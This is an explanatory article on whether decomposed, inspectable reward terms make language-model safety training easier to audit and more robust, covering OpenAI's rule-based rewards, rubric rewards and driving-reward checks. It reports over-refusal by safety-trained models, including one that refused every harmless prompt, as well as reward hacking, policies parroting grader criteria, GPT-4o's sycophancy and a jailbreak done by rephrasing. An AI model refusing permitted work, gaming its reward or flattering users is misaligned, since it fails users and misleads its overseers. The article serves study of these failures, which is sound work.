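# Do decomposed, inspectable reward terms make safety training easier to audit and more robust?

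## What are decomposed reward terms, and what would make them auditable and robust?

A decomposed reward is a scoring rule for training a language model. It grades each answer on several named qualities and combines the grades by a stated formula. Developers use such rules in safety training, where a model must learn to refuse dangerous requests, do so politely, and still answer harmless ones. The common alternative is a single overall score for each answer, usually produced by a neural network trained on human preferences. The use of decomposed rewards has spread beyond research papers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) found signs of them in the technical reports of four Chinese model families (Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4), though developers often document the practice only in part. Advocates say these rewards are easier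 to audit than a single score and harder for a model to exploit.

### One request, three answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. A polite refusal might read "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A scolding refusal might read "I'm sorry, but that request is reprehensible and I can't help with it." The chatbot might also give the user instructions.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) sketched how OpenAI might instruct a human annotator to score such answers from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement of inability gets 7, an answer loses a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and anything with disallowed content gets 1. The polite refusal therefore scores 7, the scolding one 6 and the compliant answer 1. That ranking is sensible, but someone who later finds a 6 in the records cannot tell why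 the answer lost a point, since a polite refusal that trailed off into nonsense would also have scored 6.

Named terms keep the reasons apart:

| Term | Polite refusal | Scolding refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | yes | yes | no |
| States that it cannot comply | yes | yes | no |
| Uses judgemental language | no | yes | no |
| Complies with at least part of the request | no | no | yes |

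If these terms have weights of 1, 2, −1 and −6 (invented for illustration), the totals are 3, 2 and −6. The order is the same as before, but the one-point gap between the two refusals can now be traced to the scolding term. A developer who thinks scolding matters more can change that term's weight without collecting new human ratings.

### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning turns such scores into behaviour. As OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The rule that produces the rating is the reward function, and the model in training is the policy. Many of the experiments on decomposed rewards use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt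 and compares them with one another. If answer *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Only the combined number *rᵢ* enters this formula. The separate grades in the table disappear before the policy learns anything from them. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

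A single-score reward typically comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. The basis for a score is encoded in the network's parameters, so nobody can simply read it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies learn to produce whatever reliably won approval in the comparisons, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

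A decomposed reward splits the judgement of an answer into narrower questions. A grader, usually another language model, receives the answer and one criterion, and returns either a yes or no or a probability of yes. Ordinary code can check some criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, code checks every criterion except whether the agent has refused, which requires a model's judgement. A list of weighted criteria is called a rubric, and developers often create a new one for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

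A reward can be only partly decomposed. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This version performed best overall in their tests, but an inspector can't see how the grader weighs the criteria. They concede that explicit weights are easier to interpret, but say they are hard to tune and can be brittle.

### Sums, gates and products

The usual way to combine terms is a weighted sum. With grades *gₖ* of 0 or 1 and positive weights *wₖ*, the reward is

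*R* = Σ *wₖgₖ* / Σ *wₖ*.

Some rubrics also assign negative weights to undesirable qualities. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each one the answer avoids, which keeps the total between 0 and 1. In any weighted sum, a high score on one term can offset a low score on another.

A gate blocks that exchange, because one failure overrides the rest. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, one confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for the final answer and for everything else the rubric rewards. The gate in *RUBAS* is narrower. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion gives one dimension of the rubric a penalty score, which then goes into a weighted average with the other dimensions' scores.

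Multiplying reward terms has a similar effect, but a graduated one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the reward that OpenAI used in training GPT-5 on safety-related prompts as *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation sets *s* to 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the answer is, while a borderline violation only reduces the reward. Refusals can still score well if they offer the user a safe alternative. However, each factor comes from a reward model that returns one number, so an inspector can see how safety trades against helpfulness but not what went into either score.

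### Five checks for an auditor

Auditability is how well an inspector can use the available records to find faults in the reward, its graders or the training run. It covers five checks, which require different records.

*Are the right terms listed?* The inspector compares the list with the behaviour the developer wants. The table above fails this test because it has no term for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. It would give a polite refusal its full 3 points even if the user had asked how fireworks get their colours. Writing a good list is hard for language models. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,147 pairs of answers with rubrics written by human experts. Automated judges picked the better answer 27 percentage points less often with model-generated rubrics than with the human ones. The pairs were deliberately difficult and only 7% of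 them concern safety, so the gap could well differ in safety training.

To check whether the grader applies the terms correctly, someone has to read its verdicts next to the answers. Shan and Shao warn of policies that repeat a criterion's wording, stating "I have ensured safety" without having done anything to ensure it. The verdicts can also shift during training while the text of the criterion stays fixed, for example when the developer retrains the grader. Shan and Shao suggest regrading a frozen set of answers at intervals and checking how closely the scores still correlate with the original ones, but this has not yet been tested empirically.

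An inspector can calculate some of the trade-offs that the weights imply before training starts. Gunjal and colleagues set Essential criteria at 1.0, Important ones at 0.7 and Optional ones at 0.3, so an answer that misses one essential criterion can make up the whole loss by meeting one important and one optional criterion. Explicit weights let an inspector ask whether a developer would endorse that exchange in a safety rubric. However, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally, because a grader's scores may separate good answers from bad more widely on one criterion than on another.

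Checking which term drove the training run requires logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, recommends saving every sampled answer with its score on each component, because nobody can tell what went wrong from a total score of 0.42 alone. If a developer publishes the rubric but keeps the logs private, outsiders can run at most three of these checks.

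To find out whether a model learned what the reward terms describe, an auditor has to test the trained model on cases that were not in its training. A policy that never loses points for scolding may have become courteous, or it may have learned to avoid a few phrases that trigger the grader. Both policies get the same scores in training, so inspecting the reward cannot distinguish them.

### Three senses of robustness

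Robustness is how well the intended behaviour holds up under strain, and the strain can come from training itself. A policy engages in reward hacking when it raises the measured reward while moving away from what the designers wanted. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use a formal version that goes back to earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. Let *J*(π) be the average measured reward of a policy π and *J\**(π) its average true reward. The measured reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

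*J*(π) < *J*(π′) but *J\**(π) > *J\**(π′),

so that training prefers the one that is really worse. By this standard nearly any practical reward is likely to be hackable somewhere, and what matters is whether training gets there. Over-optimisation is the usual route: the developer trains for longer, or selects more aggressively among sampled answers, and past some point true quality falls while the reward keeps rising. A reward is robust against heavier optimisation if that point comes late or never.

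Trained behaviour can also fail on prompts unlike those in training, or because somebody deliberately tries to break it. A pair of prompts from Yuan and colleagues illustrates both. OpenAI had trained its model o3 to refuse harmful requests, and o3 refused when a user asked bluntly how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, with circuit details. It supplied the same details when the prompt asked for them in the neutral language of an engineering exercise. A student might happen to write the neutral version and so put the model in a new situation, whereas an attacker would remove the giveaway words on purpose and could keep rephrasing until a version worked.

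Researchers measure resistance to attack by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw an unsafe answer. This rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Robustness in one of these senses doesn't guarantee robustness in the others. A policy might stay close to its designers' wishes through a long training run and still give an unsafe answer when a user phrases a harmful request as fiction.

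### The two claims

The first claim about auditing is that named terms and stated weights let inspectors find faults that they could miss with a single score. The bomb example largely shows why. An inspector can't compare a bare 6 with the developer's policy, but can check whether "uses judgemental language: yes" is right and whether its weight is too large or too small. A fault is also easier to repair when the inspector knows which term or weight is wrong. Mu and colleagues claim "greater control, accuracy and ease of updating" for OpenAI's rules on these grounds.

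The claim about robustness is that models trained on decomposed rewards keep to the intended behaviour better under heavier optimisation, in new situations and under attack. The best general argument for it is Wang and colleagues' proxy compression hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features, including truthfulness, tone and safety. A reward function keeps only some of that information, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, may get the same score. Training then pushes the policy towards whichever of the tied answers is easiest to produce. If so, a reward with more explicit parts should leave fewer ties to exploit. For example, a reward model may not detect scolding at all, while a separate term for scolding makes the grader check for it. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that explicit yes-or-no checks leave less room for reward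 hacking.

This mechanism is plausible, but Wang and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis to organise other people's findings. They did not test it by training matched models with and without separate terms. Some papers nonetheless treat the conclusion as established. For example, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rubric rewards as interpretable and less prone to over-optimisation in a single sentence, with a citation.

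Decomposed reward terms could make safety training easier to audit without making it more robust. An inspector sees each term separately, but the policy trains on their combination, and responses that the separate terms distinguish can receive the same total. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with three equally weighted terms, for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model began writing short, well-formatted wrong answers. Each term was reasonable and easy to read, and the per-term scores showed what was happening, but the policy still got worse. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and call it "a property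 of the aggregate, not of any individual channel." These results come from mathematics and programming, and a safety reward with a strict gate might fare better, but they show that legible terms do not by themselves make training robust. Wang and colleagues also list rubric grading among the settings in which policies learn to manipulate their evaluators.

Audits could still improve robustness indirectly, if someone reads the records and changes course in time. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is discouraging. In an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model became markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI had chosen the signals and their weights itself. Its offline tests looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began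 withdrawing it on 28 April. It later concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no weights in its account, so outsiders cannot check the diagnosis.

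## How is a rule-based safety reward built, and how well did it work?

OpenAI's rule-based reward had a forerunner that relied on human judges. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot with a list of named rules, such as not making threatening statements and not claiming to be a person. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule. DeepMind used these conversations to train a "rule model", a neural network that predicts whether an answer breaks any of the rules. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind combined the rule model with a reward model trained on which answers people preferred.

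Participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8% of the time after it was trained. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. This difference does not measure how much the separate rules helped, because DeepMind had also trained Sparrow on general preferences and given it a search tool. The approach also required people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations, according to Mu and colleagues.

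OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "rule-based reward models", in which GPT-4 itself sorted answers into categories. The report's example categories were a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, and a safe answer that was not a refusal. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) still worked.

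Mu and colleagues presented a more finely divided version, Rule-Based Rewards, at NeurIPS 2024. Their paper describes the terms, the fitting procedure and the results in enough detail to follow how the reward is built.

### From a policy to yes-or-no statements

Building the reward starts with a content policy, which sorts users' requests into categories. The paper uses a simplified policy that covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologises and says it can't comply. In a soft refusal, meant for users who may be at risk, it acknowledges the user's emotional state but still declines. In the third type, it complies. Requests on the same topic often call for different responses. For example, the model should write a story in which the main character commits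 suicide if asked, but give a soft refusal to a user who asks for a painless method.

Researchers next break the desired behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. Mu and colleagues list 21 of them, including "contains a short apology", "uses insulting language" and "refers to a policy, law or ethical code". The same proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the response type. For example, a soft refusal is required to encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal is marked down for doing so.

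Propositions let researchers settle details that annotators might otherwise decide for themselves. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators judging answers to self-harm requests preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The written rules for soft refusals favour answers that give no such resources.

Rules in this form are also easy to proofread. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, prints simplified rules for soft refusals that rate a helpful, compliant answer as ideal and a non-compliant one as unacceptable. But the announcement defines a soft refusal as one that ultimately declines the request. The paper gives almost the same rules for the "comply" response type, so the announcement's heading is probably a mistake.

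Which rules apply to a prompt depends on the response type it calls for. In the rule-based runs, an automated system labelled the training prompts by response type. Human annotators agreed with 90% of its "hard refusal" labels and 96% of its "soft refusal" labels, but only 85% of its "comply" labels. As a result, the reward favoured compliance on more than 400 training prompts for which the annotators had chosen some form of refusal. The reward penalises disallowed content under all three response types, which limits the damage, but a policy that correctly refused one of these prompts would still have lost reward. Someone who inspected only the propositions and weights would not find these labelling errors.

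### How the grader turns answers into numbers

The grader's prompt for each proposition includes a description of the policy and a few examples. The reward uses the grader's probability of "yes", so a doubtful "yes" counts for less than a confident one. Mu and colleagues call each probability a feature, φ. For the grader, they used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned only to be helpful, because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

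The reward also includes five broader features, which give the probabilities that an answer is ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, illogical or disallowed. To calculate them, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescale the results to add up to 1. Hard refusals have 20 features in total (15 proposition features and these five), soft refusals have 23 and compliance has 18.

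This overlap makes the weights harder to interpret. Judgemental language in a hard refusal affects the total through its own weight, and also by making "unacceptable" more probable and "ideal" less so. An inspector who checked only that weight would misjudge the effect of judgemental language.

To write the grader's prompts, the researchers generated 518 varied answers, labelled by hand which propositions were true of each, and revised the prompts until the grader's judgments matched the labels well. The largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy, with 96.9% for disallowed content but only 82.9% for whether an answer complied fully. These figures may overstate the grader's accuracy, since the researchers tuned the prompts on the same collection of answers. They had set aside 167 of the 518 as a test set, but do not report accuracy on those separately.

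### Fitting the weights

For a prompt *p* and an answer *c*, the total reward is

*R*_tot(*p*, *c*) = *R*_rm(*p*, *c*) + Σ *wᵢφᵢ*(*p*, *c*).

Here *R*_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, and each *wᵢ* is the weight on one feature. Because the rules are added to this single score, part of the total reward stays as opaque as before.

The developers do not choose the weights directly. They decide how answers should rank, and a fitting procedure finds weights that produce that ranking. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers to order. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and an answer with the disallowed content. The grader and other automated filters checked that each answer had the intended traits, and the model tried again if it did not. For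 every pair in which answer *a* should rank above answer *b*, the procedure calculates a hinge loss:

max(0, 1 + *R*_tot(*b*) − *R*_tot(*a*)).

The loss is zero only if the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. The procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Here is the arithmetic for the bomb request and its three possible answers, with different invented numbers. The reward model scores only helpfulness, so it gives the instructions the highest score. In this example, the grader's verdicts are all certain, so every feature is 0 or 1.

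| Answer | Reward model | Refuses (weight +1.0) | Judgemental (weight −0.8) | Disallowed (weight −2.0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good refusal | 0.2 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.3 | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disallowed answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The totals are in the right order, but the good refusal scores only 0.7 higher than the judgemental one, so that pair has a loss of max(0, 1 + 0.5 − 1.2) = 0.3. The other pairs differ by more than 1 and have no loss. A larger weight on refusing would not help, because it would raise both refusals' totals equally. Changing the judgemental weight from −0.8 to −1.1 would widen the gap to 1.0 and remove the loss.

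These weights work only with a particular reward model and grader. If the reward model had scored the instructions at 4.0, their total would have been 2.0, well above the good refusal. If the grader had put the probability of disallowed content at only 0.2, the instructions would have totalled 0.6 and beaten the judgemental refusal. The reward has no gate to prevent either outcome. OpenAI says it made the rules only as strong as needed to enforce its safety preferences, so that the reward model could still guide qualities such as writing style.

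### Testing the reward before training

Developers can test a reward of this kind before they train a policy on it. Mu and colleagues measured how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one, using answers held back from the fitting. The helpful-only reward model by itself did not separate perfect refusals, clumsy refusals and disallowed content at all. With the rules added, the error rate depended heavily on the size of the grader:

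| Grader size | Mean accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The large model was similar in size to GPT-4, and the medium one used about 0.5% as much effective computing power in training. The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss on average. Accuracy on single propositions did not rise steadily with grader size. For "states an inability to comply", it was 5.6%, 94.4%, 29.1% and 98.3%, from the smallest grader to the largest. On a yes-or-no question, 5.6% accuracy probably means the grader gave almost every answer the same verdict.

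The smallest grader still produced surprisingly few ranking errors on hard refusals, probably because the weights are fitted to the grader's probabilities. Even if a grader outputs "no" for every proposition, it may give "no" a slightly lower probability for some answers, and the fitting procedure can use that difference. Good rankings therefore do not prove that the grader judges the propositions accurately.

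In training runs with medium-sized policies, larger graders reduced over-refusal, while safety stayed about the same. With weak graders, the policy seems to have learned mainly to refuse.

### How the trained models compared

The main experiment compared three large models. OpenAI trained the helpful-only model without safety data. For the human-data model, it added ratings from annotators who had been labelling similar prompts for months. The first version of this model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, and the comparison used a second version. OpenAI fine-tuned the rule-based model on the ideal answers from the fitting data, then trained it with the reward described above. Both safety-trained models used the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common alternative to GRPO.

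Researchers on the team then judged the models' answers to 353 prompts, without knowing which model had written which:

| Model | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so a model needs to do well on both to get a high F1. The human-data model was perfectly safe in this test but refused about 15% of the harmless requests. In one sample from the paper, a user asks for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The human-data model says it can't assist, while the rule-based model explains the factors involved.

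The rule-based model's advantage over the human-data model is well outside the margin of error. Its advantage over the helpful-only model is not, since the F1 scores differ by 1.3 points and have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The helpful-only model had no safety training, but most of the prompts gave it little opportunity to be unsafe. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal, and the safety score seems to include answers to the harmless prompts as well, since no whole number of answers out of 70 gives 93.6%.

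A harder test gave a different picture. Mu and colleagues took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled five answers to each. Three automated tools then estimated the share of safe answers:

| Model | Grader's propositions | OpenAI moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Human data | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
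| Rule-based | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |

The rule-based model was much safer than the model with no safety training, but the human-data model was safer still. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in the rule-based reward, rated 4.8% of the rule-based model's answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% of the human-data model's. The mislabelled training prompts may explain some of this gap, though the researchers did not test that.

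XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The rule-based model refused about one of 198 prompts, and the human-data model refused about nine. So the rule-based model had the better balance, but not the better safety record. F1 weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer who considered unsafe answers several times worse might well have preferred the human-data model.

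General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the rule-based model scored 74.4%, compared with 75.9% for the helpful-only model and 75.6% for the human-data model.

### Which ingredient made the difference?

The human-data and rule-based models differ in who judged the answers, which examples the models learned from before reinforcement learning, and whether the safety judgements reached the policy through a reward model. To separate the effects of some of these differences, Mu and colleagues trained further versions of the medium-sized model.

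The appendix table with these results appears to have two column headings the wrong way round. As printed, it gives the human-data model 99.3% for avoiding over-refusal and 75.3% for avoiding unsafe content, which contradicts the text and all the other results. The text also says that adding rules to the human-data reward model reduced over-refusals by 16 points, which matches the table only if the headings are swapped. But the text about a model trained on outdated safety data fits the headings as printed, so the error may not affect every row. The table below swaps the headings and leaves out the outdated-data runs. "Ideal refusal style" is the share of hard refusals with no faults.

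| Medium-sized model | Ideal refusal style | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 0.0% | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human data | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human data plus rules | 83.5% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Ideal examples, no rules in the reward | 0.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Rules, fitted weights | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Rules, hand-set weights | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |

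The fourth and fifth rows give the cleanest comparison, because both models were first fine-tuned on the same ideal answers and only one had the rules in its reward. The rules raised the safety score by about 5 points but worsened over-refusal by about 2 points. They also raised ideal refusal style from 0% to 77%, so the examples alone had not been enough to teach it. Adding rules to the human-data reward had the opposite effect, with far fewer needless refusals and slightly more unsafe answers. A short list of terms could evidently correct a fault in an existing reward model without new human ratings.

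The policy still learned refusal style better from human ratings than from the rules, even though the rules spell out that style term by term. This result is more striking because the table's scores come from the same propositions as the training reward. Mu and colleagues used new prompts for the evaluation and turned the probabilities into yes-or-no labels, but they acknowledge that a grader's mistake could affect both training and evaluation. If the grader missed a kind of unsafe answer, the policy could learn to give it without the metric detecting it. The human evaluation and the external classifiers are therefore better evidence, but they cover only the three main models.

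None of these runs tests decomposition itself, which would require comparison with a model trained using the same grader and policy but one overall rating for each answer. The researchers report observing that language models classify more accurately when they get specific questions than when they have to apply a whole policy at once, but give no figures. The experiments therefore show that adding a rule-based reward works, but not how much of the benefit comes from splitting it into terms.

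### Hand-set weights and the mix of prompts

Fitted weights are harder to defend to an outsider than weights somebody chose for stated reasons. Mu and colleagues also tried a simpler option, ignoring the individual propositions and giving the five broad classes evenly spaced weights: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable but imperfect style, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. In a second run, they multiplied these weights by ten.

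The fitted weights led to fewer needless refusals, but both hand-set versions were somewhat safer. The F1 scores were 94.1 for the fitted weights, 93.1 for the hand-set ones and 92.9 for the multiplied ones, with standard errors of almost 1, so no version was clearly better overall. Developers who wanted a reward that was easier to explain could apparently have had one with little loss in the balance between safety and needless refusals.

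The size of the hand-set weights mattered much more for style. Multiplying them all by ten, which kept their ratios the same, raised ideal refusals from 3% to 68%. With the smaller weights, differences in the reward model's own scores presumably outweighed the gap between an ideal refusal and an imperfect one. An auditor who saw only that "ideal" was worth three times as much as "imperfect style" could not have predicted which result training would produce.

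Behaviour also depended on how often each kind of prompt came up in training. The rule-based model at first handled soft refusals badly. The researchers fixed this by raising the number of soft-refusal prompts from about a quarter of the number of "comply" prompts to roughly the same number, without changing any rule. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to "comply" prompts also shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal. An audit should therefore include the prompt mix, even though it is not part of the reward function.

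### What the tests leave out, and later use

Mu and colleagues did not run a dedicated jailbreak test. The appendix has one relevant sample, in which a long role-play with a character named Anarchy ends in a request for malicious code. The helpful-only model wrote the code, and the other two models refused. Some of the WildChat prompts may also have been jailbreaks, but the paper does not report them separately. Its results therefore concern ordinary unsafe requests and provide little evidence about how the models would handle a determined attacker. DeepMind's test of Sparrow was more demanding in this respect because participants were trying to make the model fail.

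The method also depends on rules that are easy to judge. It is easy to tell whether an answer contains an apology, but Mu and colleagues expect more trouble with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. They use rules for what can be stated exactly and a reward model trained on human preferences for the rest. This is practical, but it leaves the qualities that are hardest to define in the part of the reward that nobody can inspect.

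OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. It did not publish the production rules or weights, and the paper says its example policy does not reflect any real one. OpenAI released code and example data on 19 July 2024 and had not updated them by May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *safety-rbr-code-and-data*, a catalogue entry for the repository. The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe for GPT-5 has no list of propositions, so the design may have changed considerably since the rule-based rewards paper.

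Other researchers have applied the idea to AI agents that use software tools. *RUBAS* uses one such reward as a baseline. That reward has three yes-or-no checks: whether the agent used a tool, whether all the tools it used were safe, and whether it refused. It multiplies the relevant checks instead of adding them.

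## What faults can inspectors find when the terms are separate?

Mu and colleagues compared their rule-based model with their second attempt at a model trained on human data. The first attempt had refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation because of a fault in its reward model, which gave only an overall score. The case is therefore a useful test of whether separate terms would have exposed the fault.

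### Why one model refused everything

For that reward model, annotators collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. OpenAI had asked for varied answers but had not said how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among their answers, and only a third did. The data therefore contained three times as many refusals ranked high as refusals ranked low. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but the imbalance was enough to degrade the policy.

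The researchers later averaged the reward model's scores on harmless prompts and found that refusals scored almost as high as helpful answers. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that on a harmless prompt a helpful answer scores 1.0 and a refusal 0.9, while on a dangerous prompt a refusal scores 1.0 and compliance −1.0. If the policy cannot tell which kind of prompt it has, and the probability of danger is *q*, refusing earns more on average when

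0.9(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* > 1.0(1 − *q*) − 1.0*q*,

which is true for any *q* above about 5%. Training would push the policy to refuse anything that looked even slightly like a dangerous request. A term for "refuses a harmless request" with a weight of −1 would cut the score of a needless refusal from 0.9 to −0.1, and the threshold would rise to about 35%.

An explicit term of this kind can penalise a needless refusal in training even if the annotators collected few examples of such refusals, provided that the labelling system has marked the prompt as harmless and the grader recognises the refusal. Mu and colleagues make a slightly too strong claim, that rule-based rewards avoid the problem entirely because the instructions go straight into the reward and no reward model has to learn them from examples. Their own rule-based policies also refused too much when the grader was weak.

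OpenAI discovered this fault only after a reinforcement learning run, but it could have found it earlier without separate terms. Someone could have counted the low-ranked refusals in the data, or run a few hundred refusals of harmless prompts through the reward model before training the policy. Both checks work on a single-score reward, but somebody has to think of them. A developer who writes a list of terms has to decide, for each type of prompt, whether a refusal counts for or against the answer.

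Repairs are also quicker with separate terms. When the researchers found a fault in a rule-based grader, they could rewrite its prompt, and the correction applied to all the data at once. To fix the human data, they replaced one of the imperfect answers to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a handmade list of about 50, then trained a new reward model. A gap in the annotators' instructions could mean discarding ratings or collecting them again.

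### Eight checks on driving rewards

Research on self-driving cars offers a larger set of cases. Its reward functions are usually sums of named terms for such things as speed, lane position and collisions, which ordinary code can measure without a grader. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used such rewards and examined ten of them in detail. They applied eight "sanity checks":

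| Check | What the inspector looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers had such terms, and none of the 8 examined in detail gave a guarantee |
| Preference order | Whether the reward ranks two trips as people would | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
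| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in the trained policy that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases and one mild one |
| Missing terms | Outcomes that matter but have no term | No count |
| Redundant terms | Outcomes that two terms both measure | No count |
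| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the trained policy looks good | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a real fault. Knox and colleagues treat the other four as warnings. OpenAI's rule-based reward would trigger the redundancy warning because its propositions overlap with its broader quality classes.

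Shaping terms can work against good driving. In a mild case, one team rewarded its simulated racing car for staying near the centre of the track, then reported that the car failed to take the best line because it kept to the centre. Another paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space, which anyone would prefer. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point for every metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a completely wrecked car. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashed would earn about 501 points and the parked car none. A completed trip would earn 1,003, so the reward did favour arriving safely over crashing,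 but almost entirely because a crashed car missed the points for the rest of the route.

### How many safe trips pay for a crash?

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For those two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score.

One of the two came from a study of cars turning at intersections. It gave 1 point for getting across, deducted 10 for a collision, and deducted 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that passed. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing took 4 seconds and that the attempt ended after 20 seconds if the car did not move. The three possible outcomes then score as follows:

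- Crossing safely: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
- Crashing halfway: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1
- Staying put: −(100 × 0.01) = −1

If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1,

so *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. That is roughly five safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the car would cover 0.11 km per collision. The penalty of 10 looks severe beside a prize of 1, yet a policy that crashed on one attempt in six would score as well as a car that stayed where it was.

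The other reward, the strictest of the nine, had its indifference point at about 1 km per collision. That crash rate is still about 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

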